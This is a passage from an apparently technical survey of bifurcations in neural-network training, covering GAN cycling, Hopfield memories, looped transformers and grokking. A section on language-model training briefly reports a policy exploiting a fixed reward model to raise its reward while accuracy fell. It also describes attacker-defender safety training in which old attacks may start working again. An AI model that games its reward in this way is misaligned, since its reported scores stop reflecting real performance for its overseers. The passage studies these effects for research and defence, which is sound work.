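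Both results give developers reason to care about the edge of stability, but neither shows that 2/η is a threshold for new behavior. The oscillation changes the solution gradually, moving the weights toward flatter regions over many steps. Full-batch training can spend most of its time with the sharpness at 2/η, so a sudden new skill or bad habit that appeared during that time would still need a separate explanation.

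## Two learners trained against each other

An equilibrium between two networks trained against each other can lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, the kind that makes a bridge deck flutter. This cannot happen at a minimum of a single loss, even with momentum. The edge of stability involves a flip bifurcation instead.

### Why a single loss rules out a Hopf bifurcation

Gradient flow follows dw/dt = −∇L(w), so near a minimum its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss with their signs reversed. The matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, so these eigenvalues are real, and gradient flow cannot produce the complex pair that a Hopf bifurcation needs.

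Another argument rules out cycles anywhere in weight space. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², so it falls as long as the weights are moving. A cycle is therefore impossible, because it would have to return to its starting weights and so to its starting loss. This argument fails for finite steps, which can raise the loss, but the minimum can still undergo only a flip bifurcation.

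Momentum adds a memory of the previous step and makes complex pairs possible. For step size α, momentum β and curvature λ, the two multipliers solve

z² − (1 + β − αλ)z + β = 0

The product of the two multipliers is β, so a complex pair has modulus √β. With β = 0.9 this is about 0.95, and the weights oscillate around the minimum with shrinking amplitude, like a damped pendulum. Stability ends only when a real multiplier reaches −1, at αλ = 2(1 + β). *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold for Nesterov momentum, a common variant, from the same condition.

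Sustained cycles can still exist farther away. Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč (2026), in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*, study a standard choice of α and β on convex losses. Once the largest curvature reaches 9 + 4√5 (about 17.9) times the smallest, some losses have runs that approach a cycle of three points instead of the minimum. Small disturbances around a smooth minimum still die out under this tuning, so the cycle does not come from a loss of stability there.

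Adam also divides each step by a running average of gradient size. If that scaling is held fixed, the momentum argument applies and stability again ends in a flip. In practice the scaling changes, because overshooting enlarges the gradients, which shrinks the next steps. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) proves for a simple quadratic loss that this feedback permits a two-point cycle exactly at the threshold, with the gradient reversing at every step. Fong and Yang observed such reversals in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium. They also found four-point cycles below the threshold, but only for settings far from Adam's usual ones.

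Papers sometimes use the term "Hopf bifurcation" loosely. *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer* (2022) calls the onset of cycles in Adam a Hopf bifurcation, but its formula for the critical learning rate gives the threshold for a flip bifurcation.

### The Dirac-GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the artificial data from real data. The generator adjusts its weights θ to lower an objective L, while the discriminator adjusts its weights ψ to raise it. The influence of ψ on θ therefore has the opposite sign to the influence of θ on ψ, so the matrix that governs small deviations is no longer symmetric and can have complex pairs of eigenvalues. Training also does not have to lower any single loss.

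Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this situation to two parameters. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data sit at 0 and the generator places all its output at a single point θ. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, with high scores for data it takes to be artificial. A gradient penalty of strength γ discourages a steep discriminator. Near the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0, the equations are

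dθ/dt = −cψ

dψ/dt = cθ − γψ

The coupling c is 0.5 for the original GAN loss. If θ is positive, the discriminator raises ψ, which pushes θ back toward 0. ψ is still positive when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots to negative values and the discriminator has to reverse its slope.

Without the penalty, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the two parameters circle forever. The starting point determines the circle's radius, and a disturbance moves the system to another circle. This is not yet the counterpart of flutter, because a fluttering structure returns to one particular amplitude after a disturbance.

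Real training takes steps of finite size h. If both players update at once and γ is below 2c, the multipliers are

1 − hγ/2 ± ih√(c² − γ²/4)

and their squared modulus is

1 − hγ + h²c²

The equilibrium loses stability when the modulus of its multipliers reaches 1, at h = γ/c². For c = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this threshold is h = 0.4. The multipliers there are about 0.98 ± 0.20i, so one rotation takes about 31 steps, whereas a flip repeats every two. At h = 0.2, a deviation shrinks to roughly 60% of its size in 100 steps. At h = 0.6, a small deviation grows more than fourfold over the same number of steps.

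The damping comes from the gradient penalty, which removes hγ from the squared modulus at each step. The driving comes from the term h²c². Each player responds to where the other was at the start of the step, so the pair moves along a tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. The coupling alone only rotates the system, and the finite step turns that rotation into growth. Mescheder and colleagues prove that without the penalty to offset this growth, simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate.

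Changing the order of the updates shows how strongly this delay affects stability. If the generator is updated first and the discriminator responds to its new position, the squared modulus becomes 1 − hγ, and the complex pair can no longer reach the boundary. With the same c and γ, the equilibrium remains stable up to h ≈ 3.62, where it undergoes a flip bifurcation. Longer delays can also produce a Hopf bifurcation in continuous time, and *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that one occurs with soft onset at a critical delay.

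The nonlinear terms again determine what replaces the equilibrium. For the original GAN loss with simultaneous updates, a third-order expansion shows a soft onset. The cycle's amplitude in θ is about 0.18 at h = 0.401 and 0.36 at h = 0.404, so quadrupling the distance from the threshold doubles the amplitude. If the loss is linear, the third-order terms vanish, and although the same complex pair crosses at h = γ/c², the parameters then spiral outward without limit. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) describes a similar degeneracy in rock-paper-scissors, where a limit cycle appears only if the payoffs are noisy.

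So the Dirac-GAN meets the strict definition, because it has two adjustable control parameters, h and γ, a steady drive from fixed objectives, and an equilibrium that demonstrably loses stability. But it has only two dimensions, so it cannot show that a few directions would dominate in a large network.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that the mechanism carries over to realistic GANs. Natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and the basic objective does not flatten the discriminator in directions that leave this surface. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a gradient penalty makes training converge near an equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. In their experiments, the penalty also stabilized training on large image datasets, where GANs without it soon produced only a few kinds of image. They add that convergence is hard to measure in high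 dimensions, so these results are stronger evidence that the penalty works than they are for any particular threshold.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) instead adds damping to the velocity of the parameters. This ended the oscillation in the Dirac-GAN, and the paper reports that it also helped StyleGAN2-ada, a high-resolution image generator. The paper's guarantee requires damping greater than twice a bound on the second derivatives, and for a real network that bound would have to be estimated.

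### Cycles among learning agents

A Hopf-type threshold can appear even when the learners' objectives are not exactly opposed. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, study two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both gain from mutual cooperation but each is tempted to defect. Each agent keeps a value estimate for each action and updates only the one it has just played. As the agents give more weight to future rewards, the single steady state undergoes a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation with soft onset, and a stable cycle forms around it. Earlier models of the same algorithm updated all estimates at once. The weight on future rewards dropped out of their equations, so they could not show this threshold.

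The threshold has a closed formula in a model from *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026). A large population repeatedly chooses between two congested resources, such as roads, one of which carries a small risk of disaster. People shift toward the better option with strength a, and a shared memory of the risk updates at speed k. Without the memory, the state is a single number, so a complex pair of eigenvalues is impossible. With the memory and the parameter values from Metaxas and Sapsis's simulations, the formula gives a threshold of a ≈ 18.4 for k = 0.865.

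But the eigenvalues give only a partial warning here. At a = 14.02, well below the threshold, a cycle of three states already coexists with the stable equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. Closer to the threshold, chaotic states also coexist with the equilibrium. Yet every trajectory that starts with both options in use has a long-run average equal to the equilibrium, so someone who monitored only averages would miss all of this.

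In a model of agents covering an area against an adversary, the control parameter is the ratio of the two sides' learning speeds. *Game-Theoretic Area Coverage Control with Cooperative-Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a Hopf bifurcation occurs when the agent learns too slowly relative to the adversary. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) documents sustained oscillations but does not call them a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, because its system does not meet the first two of the three conditions: one complex pair of multipliers on the unit circle, all other multipliers inside it, and a nonzero first Lyapunov coefficient.

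Fewer exact thresholds are known for larger games. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give an efficient test of whether a given cycle is stable under two classic learning rules, for any number of players. The test identifies which cycles can persist, but not the parameter value at which a cycle first appears. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) simulates up to 250 agents on random networks. In sparse networks, learning converges even if agents explore little, while in dense ones the amount of exploration required rises quickly with the number of agents. This looks like a stability boundary, but simulations alone don't show which bifurcation occurs there.

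For neural networks, the best recent evidence comes from self-play, where a program learns by playing against itself. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compared plain self-play with a version that pulls the policy toward its own running average. In small games defined by a payoff table, a pull of strength β scales the rotating multipliers by 1 − β. With β = 0.02, a pair on the unit circle therefore moves inside it, to modulus 0.98.

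Savcı then trained networks on board games, froze them, and trained new opponents to exploit them. These opponents won 79% of Connect Four games against plain self-play and 43% against the averaged version, and 94% and 55% in Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, plain self-play improved steadily and ended up harder to exploit: opponents won 25% of games against it and 43% against the averaged version. Damping therefore helped where plain self-play failed to settle and hurt where it settled on its own, which fits the theory. However, the main sign of cycling in the board games was a training curve that stopped improving, and in Hex every method got stuck because the game was too hard for the learner.

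### How much language-model training is two-sided

Most language model training optimizes one objective at a time. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize a loss on given data. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model or an automatic checker raises one expected reward, so the symmetry argument also covers its idealized form. Many practical versions also train a second network to predict the reward. The two networks then have different objectives, so the eigenvalues are no longer guaranteed to be real, but this does not show that an oscillation occurs.

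Both models learn when the reward model is also trained on the policy's outputs. *Cooper* (2025) compares fixed and updated reward models on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. In this experiment, updating the reward model prevented a collapse and caused no visible oscillation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a generator against a model that scores its reasoning, proves convergence for a regularized method but leaves open whether training is stable at large scale.

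Safety training offers the closest match to a GAN. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trains an attacking model and several defending models simultaneously. The attacker finds a strategy, the defenders learn to block it, and the attacker moves on to another. OpenAI regards this as healthy, and the defenders did improve against attacks outside their training. The pattern would be a cycle if old attacks began to work again. *DACE* (2026) treats that as a danger, measures it as the average rise in the success of earlier attacks against the current defender, and counters it by continuing to replay old attacks. A similar method worked in *Digital Red Queen* (2026), where language models write programs that fight one another. Keeping ten past opponents instead of one reduced rock-paper-scissors relations among the winners by 77%.

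Developers already use several kinds of damping. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports better safety when a moving average of the model, rather than its latest version, generates the training responses. For models that learn from pairwise preferences, *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which acts much like γ in the Dirac-GAN. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes one side while the other trains. This removes the delay within a step, but long phases can be less stable. In the unpenalized Dirac-GAN with c = 0.5, alternating single updates remain bounded near the equilibrium up to h = 4, while alternating blocks of ten do so only up to h = 0.4.

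Reward curves alone can't show whether any of these systems is near a Hopf threshold. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a limit cycle can produce a flat return curve, so training looks finished while the policies keep rotating. A better test would be to save attackers throughout a run and replay them against later defenders, at several fixed learning rates. Near a soft Hopf threshold, old attacks should start working again at regular intervals, and these swings in success should shrink toward zero as the learning rate is lowered toward the threshold.

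## Memories that appear and vanish in recurrent networks

The edge of stability and the cycling of adversarial learners are bifurcations at the training level. Recurrent networks can also bifurcate at the network level, because their activity can continue after training stops. In some of these networks, a memory is a stable state of the activity, so storing a new memory requires a new stable state.

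The classic example is the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other and each connection is equally strong in both directions. To recall a stored pattern, a user sets the neurons to an incomplete or noisy version of it and lets the activity settle. All the starting points that lead to a stable state make up its basin of attraction, which determines which cues recall the memory.

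Pineda argued in 1988 that a recurrent network with a single stable state has to bifurcate before it can store several patterns. But Doya warned in 1993 that bifurcations could disrupt training, and most later work treated them as a nuisance. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) proved part of Doya's warning in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*. They showed that in recurrent networks whose neurons pass on positive signals and block negative ones, some bifurcations send the gradient of the loss to infinity and others send it to zero.

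### A learning network has no parameter to vary

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, set out to find bifurcations during learning and began with an objection to the whole idea. In their network, the activity xᵢ of neuron i and the weight ωᵢⱼ between neurons i and j follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ F(ωᵢⱼ)F(xⱼ) + A Iᵢ(t)

dωᵢⱼ/dt = (−ωᵢⱼ + F(xᵢ)F(xⱼ))/B

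F is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and I(t) is the training input. The second equation is a Hebbian learning rule, which pushes a weight up when the activities of its two neurons have the same sign and down when the signs differ.

The constants g, A and B never change during training, and the weights are part of the state, so the system's parameters are fixed and it has no bifurcations. Treating the weights as parameters doesn't immediately solve this. With 81 neurons there are 81 × 80/2 = 3,240 weights, all changing at once, and the activity changes with them, so it never settles at any one setting of the weights. The number of training epochs, or passes through the data, can't be the parameter either, because it only takes whole values.

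Their solution uses two time variables, one for training and one for the network's activity. They stop training at time t, remove the input, freeze the weights and let the activity run in a separate time t′. The frozen network is an ordinary dynamical system, and all 3,240 of its weights depend on t alone. As t increases, the weights trace a curve through weight space. A bifurcation occurs where this curve crosses a surface separating networks with different sets of stable states.

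This is a sound answer, and it avoids the delay that a drifting parameter usually causes, since each frozen network has unlimited time to settle. But t is a weaker parameter than wind speed because it marks a position on one particular training path. Training on the patterns in a different order would produce a different path with different critical times. Essex and colleagues think the method could in principle apply to any recurrent network and any learning rule. Gradient descent moves the weights in jumps, but one could join successive weight vectors with straight lines and vary the position along them smoothly.

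### Six patterns in 81 neurons

The training set consisted of six random patterns, each assigning +1 or −1 to every neuron. The network received each pattern for 12 time units, and the sequence repeated every 72 units until t = 6,000. The initial weights were close to zero, so at first the only stable state was the origin, where all activity is zero and nothing is stored.

At t = 6.5 the origin lost its stability in a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one steady state becomes unstable and two new stable ones branch off on opposite sides of it. The timing can be checked by hand. Near zero, F is almost linear with slope 1.4, so the largest eigenvalue at the origin is −1 + 1.4gs, where s is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of F(ωᵢⱼ). With g = 0.3, the eigenvalue at the origin reaches zero when s ≈ 2.38. While the network receives its first pattern, all the weights grow to roughly the same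 size w, with signs set by the pattern, and s is about 80F(w). The threshold is therefore w ≈ 0.021. Since the weights approach ±1 on a timescale of B = 300, they reach this threshold after about 6.5 time units.

The later bifurcations happen away from the origin, where no such shortcut exists, so Essex and colleagues located them numerically. These were saddle-node bifurcations, which can create or destroy a stable state. The table lists the ones that did so in the intervals the researchers examined closely.

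| Training time t | Bifurcation | Effect on stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | pitchfork | two replace the origin |
| 22.88 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two appear |
| about 35.9 | two pairs of saddle-nodes | four appear |
| about 509 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two vanish |
| about 522.4 | one pair of saddle-nodes | two appear |
| about 6,065, after a switch to new patterns | one pair of saddle-nodes | two vanish |

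The saddle-nodes come in pairs because whenever x is a steady state of the frozen network, so is −x. A pattern that creates one stable state therefore also creates its mirror image. The mirror image often matches none of the patterns, and Essex and colleagues see this as a possible source of spurious memories, which are stable states nobody intended to store.

Several patterns can also share one stable state. To see which patterns each state held, the researchers started the frozen network from each pattern, from points close to it and from 1,000 random points. At t = 200, pattern 3 had its own state and the other five patterns shared one. By t = 500, pattern 5 also had its own state, but by t = 2,000 it had lost that state and rejoined the shared one. Training ended with eight stable states, of which three were spurious and five were memories, including a blend of patterns 1 and 5.

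Repeating the procedure with six other random patterns, drawn in the same way, produced a separate memory for each pattern. The weights had evolved similarly in both runs. The number of patterns and how they were generated were therefore not enough to predict what the network would store. Two sets are too few to show how often storage fails.

This network cannot flutter because its weights are symmetric, which makes its eigenvalues real for the same reason as in gradient flow on a single loss. Essex and colleagues note that oscillations are impossible. The closest engineering counterpart is a column that buckles to one side under a load. The repeated patterns steadily drive the weights, but once the weights are frozen, the network receives no input and settles.

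### Forgetting as a bifurcation

The two states that vanished near t = 509 did so while the network was still training on its original patterns. Just before that, each stable state moved close to an unstable one. The largest eigenvalue of the stable state rose toward zero, while that of the unstable state fell toward zero. This is direct evidence of a saddle-node bifurcation, much stronger than a drop in accuracy would be. Essex and colleagues leave open whether either of these states held a valid memory.

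In the last experiment, Essex and colleagues switched the trained network to a new set of patterns at t = 6,000. At about t = 6,065, during the first pass through the new set, one of the old memories merged with an unstable state and vanished, along with its spurious mirror image. When training on new material abruptly destroys what a network learned before, as it did here, machine learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Essex and colleagues argue that forgetting within one task and forgetting after a switch are essentially the same phenomenon, because the same kind of bifurcation causes both.

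A network with three neurons has only three weights, so the entire surface on which the pitchfork occurs can be drawn. Inside the surface the origin is the only stable state, and outside it there are two others. Each new pattern changed the direction in which the weights moved, so their path zigzagged. It left the enclosed region at t ≈ 48, re-entered it at 52 and left it again at 79. Between 52 and 79 the network stored nothing. The two stable states that appeared at 79 were in different places from the earlier pair because the weights had changed in the meantime, so the original memories did not return.

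For 81 neurons, Essex and colleagues computed only a three-dimensional slice of one such surface. They inferred from the zigzagging path and the apparently close spacing of the surfaces that forgetting in the large network means crossing back over a surface the weights had crossed earlier. The evidence that stable states vanished doesn't depend on this inference, because the researchers followed those states and their eigenvalues directly.

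Recall can also change abruptly without a bifurcation. The boundaries between basins move as the weights change. If a boundary passes over a cue, the cue starts to retrieve a different memory even though every stable state still exists. Recording only which memory a cue retrieves is not enough to distinguish this from the loss of a stable state.

### Sudden learning without a bifurcation

Essex and colleagues criticize an earlier study for relying on indirect signs of this kind. In *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?*, a 2024 workshop paper, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained recurrent networks on short-term memory tasks. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose quickly, and they attributed the rise to high-dimensional bifurcations. Essex and colleagues object that the study redefined a bifurcation as a qualitative change in the arrangement of slow points (states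 where the activity almost stops) and detected one by a sudden change in the loss. The study also plotted performance against whole epochs and did not clearly classify the stable states involved.

The objection matters because the definition makes the argument circular. If a bifurcation is defined by a jump in the loss, finding the two together is not evidence that one causes the other.

Later work by the same group supports the criticism. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained 100 networks to remember two numbers and output their sum. They restricted the connections so that a single number described each network's state and its steady states could be counted from the equation. Of the 97 networks that learned the task, about a fifth had only one steady state during and after the jump in accuracy,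 and so never bifurcated. These networks instead developed a flat region where activity moved too slowly to lose the stored number during a trial. On average, the number of steady states rose when accuracy jumped, so bifurcations often accompanied learning but were not necessary for it.

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, work out how this can happen, using the standard saddle-node equation:

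dκ/dt = r + κ²

Just past the threshold, where r is small and positive, the activity κ stays near zero for a time π/(2√r) before it moves away. This slow region is called a ghost because it lies where the two steady states merged. A network can use it as a timer. If the network's output must stay off until time T and on from T to 2T, the best value of r is π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100.

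Training started at ten times the best value. With a small learning rate, the loss stayed high and then fell abruptly around epoch 1,500. Because r stayed positive throughout, training never reached the bifurcation at r = 0. The drop was steep because a small change in r greatly changes the escape time when r is small.

Too large a learning rate can stop learning by pushing r below a quarter of its best value, where the output never turns on during a trial and the gradient is zero. In this model, the critical learning rate is (3π⁴/32)T⁻⁵, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, and doubling the delay lowers it 32-fold. In a network of 100 neurons, a high learning rate carried training through the saddle-node bifurcation, which ended learning instead of producing it. The gradient almost vanished, and the network never recovered.

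### Why learning narrows near a threshold

Center manifold reduction explains why a few directions can govern a network's activity near a bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown extend the argument to learning. They study the sensitivity matrix, which describes how each point of the network's activity responds to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent multiplies the errors in the activity by this matrix to get the weight update, so an error has little effect on learning if its product with the matrix is small.

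Near a bifurcation, one part of this matrix becomes very large. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation from the steady state by m, so that after 100 steps the deviation is m¹⁰⁰ times its initial size. A small change in m changes m¹⁰⁰ by about 100 × m⁹⁹ times as much. This factor is about 0.003 for m = 0.9 but 100 for m = 1. When the multiplier is close to the stability boundary, the effects of a weight change accumulate instead of dying out, but only along the critical direction. The errors then act on the weights almost entirely through that direction, or through two directions for a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation.

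Their theorem bounds the error of this approximation, provided that the activity stays near the bifurcating state and the weights can move the system toward or away from the threshold. Sensitivities unrelated to the bifurcation must also stay bounded while the critical one grows, and the critical direction must interact only weakly with the others. The approximation can fail when bifurcations lie close together.

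To test it, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built networks with 32 neurons and 1,056 adjustable numbers, and mixed a known bifurcation into otherwise random, stable connections. They measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity, at decreasing distances from the threshold. They also compared the full matrix with the theoretical prediction, without fitting the prediction to the matrix. The table gives averages over five networks at the smallest distance tested. In a transcritical bifurcation, two steady states meet and exchange stability.

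| Bifurcation | Effective rank | Error in predicted sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The agreement is close, but the networks were designed to contain one isolated bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown do not claim that random networks generally behave so cleanly.

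When a network learns several tasks, this narrowing can make one task worse even as the total loss falls, an effect they call tunnel vision. Let a₁ and a₂ be the overlaps of two tasks' errors with the dominant direction. The loss on task m then changes at a rate proportional to −aₘ(a₁ + a₂). If a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, this expression equals −6 for the first task and 2 for the second, so the first loss falls three times as fast as the second rises.

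This pattern appeared in a network that had to settle into one of two steady states from some starting points and approach a cycle from others. Around step 8,800, the loss for the steady states dropped suddenly while the loss for the cycle rose, and the cycle took far longer to learn. The network could eventually produce both behaviors, so a lack of capacity does not explain this. The theory correctly predicted the direction of most of the main changes, with a few large misses. Rescaling the updates along the three leading directions removed the large swings in the loss, but rescaling them along only one did not.

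Tunnel vision suggests that forgetting can also happen in a different way than it does in the Hopfield network. Near a bifurcation, one task can dominate the update and make performance on another worse, even if all the stable states the other task needs still exist.

The largest system they examined was a recurrent network trained on 15 cognitive tasks. They kept the weights fixed and varied an input that signals whether to remember a stimulus or respond to it. The sensitivity peaked at different input values for different tasks. In one memory task, the peaks coincided with changes they had independently found in the network's steady states. At the response end of the input range, the network had a single stable state, while near the memory end it had a ring of nearly motionless states that could hold the stimulus. This is good evidence that the sensitivity measure works in a less artificial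 network. It doesn't show that training passed through a bifurcation, because the control parameter was the input, and they measured the strength of the sensitivity, not its rank.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that narrowing can occur without an exact bifurcation. The ghost is a plausible example, because activity passes through it slowly along a single direction even though no steady state exists. A peak in sensitivity or a collapse in rank is therefore not enough to identify a bifurcation. The same caution applies to single directions linked to misaligned behavior in language models.

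### What carries over to transformers

Most large language models are transformers. In a standard transformer, the forward pass is the computation that produces the next piece of text. Activity passes once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. Because the pass doesn't apply the same rule repeatedly, it has no steady state that could lose stability and no basin of attraction. Catastrophic forgetting in such a model therefore can't be the disappearance of a stable state within the forward pass. For a fixed input, the output probabilities change continuously with the weights, though possibly very steeply.

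Some of the methods carry over to transformers. Researchers can freeze a transformer at any point in training, compare its behavior across saved versions, and calculate its matrix of sensitivities. If one direction dominates that matrix, the rule for competing tasks also holds, because it follows from the chain rule whatever the cause of the dominance. But the reason to expect such dominance in recurrent networks doesn't apply, because no multiplier near 1 acts repeatedly within a transformer's forward pass.

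Repetition does occur on other timescales. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* distinguishes the timescales of depth, training and generation. The edge of stability occurs during training. During generation, a model repeatedly applies the same weights to a text that includes its own earlier output, which makes cycles possible in principle. But the text grows with every step and consists of discrete symbols, so the eigenvalue test doesn't apply directly.

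Looped transformers are a closer match because they apply the same block of layers many times before producing an output. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of these models on 256 mathematics problems and compared their activity after each loop with that after 128 loops. Three of the models, Huginn-0125, Parcae and a converted version of Llama, quickly approached steady states, while Ouro kept drifting. In separate tests on untrained models, every design was unstable unless it received the original input again at every loop.

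In three converted models, the largest multiplier of the loop's linear part was between 0.45 and 0.52 in absolute value, well below the stability limit of 1. This measurement leaves out the nonlinear part, so it doesn't show how close the complete models are to a bifurcation.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that within a single looped model, Huginn, different positions in a text settle after different numbers of loops, and later positions sometimes settle before earlier ones. Some newer models are explicitly designed to settle, such as those in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which repeat a block until its output almost stops changing. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that the steady state must also attract nearby states, because rounding errors disturb every step and the computation would rarely if ever reach a steady state that repelled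 nearby states.

*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) applies bifurcation theory directly to such models. It finds that trained looped transformers can be in either of two regimes, one associated with a saddle-node bifurcation and the other with a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. In the saddle-node regime, the time needed to solve a problem follows a scaling law, but the other regime has no corresponding law. A model's initial weights strongly affect which regime it ends up in. The method of Essex and colleagues could show when the regime is decided. This would involve saving the weights throughout training, looping each frozen version until it settles, and tracking how its multipliers change from one version to the next.

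## Delayed generalization in small networks

In grokking, a small network memorizes its training examples and then, often thousands of steps later, abruptly begins to answer correctly on examples it has never seen. Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. Any bifurcation that causes grokking would have to happen at the training level, because a standard transformer's forward pass has no steady state.

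The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs of numbers. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs with AdamW. Nine of ten runs had memorized their training pairs by step 800. On average, accuracy on the unseen pairs did not pass 99% until step 1,840.

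### Weight decay as drive and control parameter

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. λ qualifies as a control parameter, and the decay could also be the steady drive. Once the network has memorized its examples, the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes, but decay keeps shrinking the weights. In modular addition, the solution that generalizes needs smaller weights than the one that memorizes the examples.

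Truong and colleagues turn this into a formula for the delay between memorizing and generalizing:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem/V_post)

V is the sum of the squared weights, which falls from V_mem at memorization to V_post after grokking, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks. Across the ten runs, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, while the measured average was 1,000. The fitted γ was 0.0014 per step. Truong and colleagues compare it with ηλ = 0.001 and attribute the excess to AdamW. But a sum of squares shrinks twice as fast as the weights, so decay alone would give 0.002. V therefore shrank more slowly than it would have under decay alone, probably because the training gradient partly counteracted the decay.

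They then varied the decay, with ten runs at each setting.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

The table seems to show two thresholds, one between 0.01 and 0.1 and another somewhere above 1.

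### The lower threshold depends on when training stops

The runs at weight decays of 0.01 and 0.001 lasted only 15,000 steps. Excluding the time spent memorizing, the delay was roughly 12,000 steps at a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 at 1.0, so it was nearly inversely proportional to the decay. If that continues, a network needs about 120,000 steps at 0.01 and 1.2 million at 0.001, which are about 8 and 80 times the length of the runs. At 0.01, the sum of squared weights had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877 and was still falling when the run ended. The sweep therefore provides no real evidence of a lower threshold for weight decay.

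Longer training runs support the same conclusion. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply at once for up to 250,000 steps. The models generalized at every positive weight decay tested, though addition took about 98,000 steps at a decay of 0.1. Grokking time for addition was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, with their product between 8,100 and 9,800 at every setting from 0.1 to 0.5. This relationship holds on both sides of 0.3, the approximate critical value that Xu suggests separates fast from slow grokking.

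Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive such a boundary from the length of training. In their theory, the smallest learning rate that produces grokking within T steps is approximately proportional to 1/(λT), so doubling the length of the run halves that rate. They trained networks on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and decays and found the predicted pattern. This boundary is not a bifurcation, because it depends on how long the network is trained.

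That leaves zero weight decay as a possible boundary. Xu's networks did not generalize without decay in runs of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, any positive decay λ lowers the multiplier along flat directions of the training loss from 1 to 1 − ηλ. Stability changes at zero, but all positive values of λ are on the same side of that change. Zero is also not a boundary for all networks, since Golechha reported grokking without weight decay on image and text data in 2024.

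The failures at high decay have a different cause. At a decay of 5.0, decay overwhelms learning and the network never memorizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which lacks AdamW's adaptive step sizes, training already failed at 1.0, and nearly all the weights shrank to zero. This collapsed network resembles the Hopfield network's silent state, which is stable only while decay outweighs growth. A true bifurcation is plausible here, but confirming it would require calculating the eigenvalues of the collapsed state. Even if confirmed, it would explain why some networks fail to learn, but not the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

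### A bifurcation in a probe

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, argues that a bifurcation does precede grokking, but thousands of steps before anyone can see its effect. Yang attaches a probe to the network, a small statistical model that describes the network's internal activity as K clusters. Each cluster has a center, and all clusters share a precision b, which is high when they are narrow. At first, all the centers sit together at the mean of the activity. The second derivatives of the probe's loss determine whether they stay there. The relevant eigenvalues are

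(b/K) × (1 − bσᵢ²)

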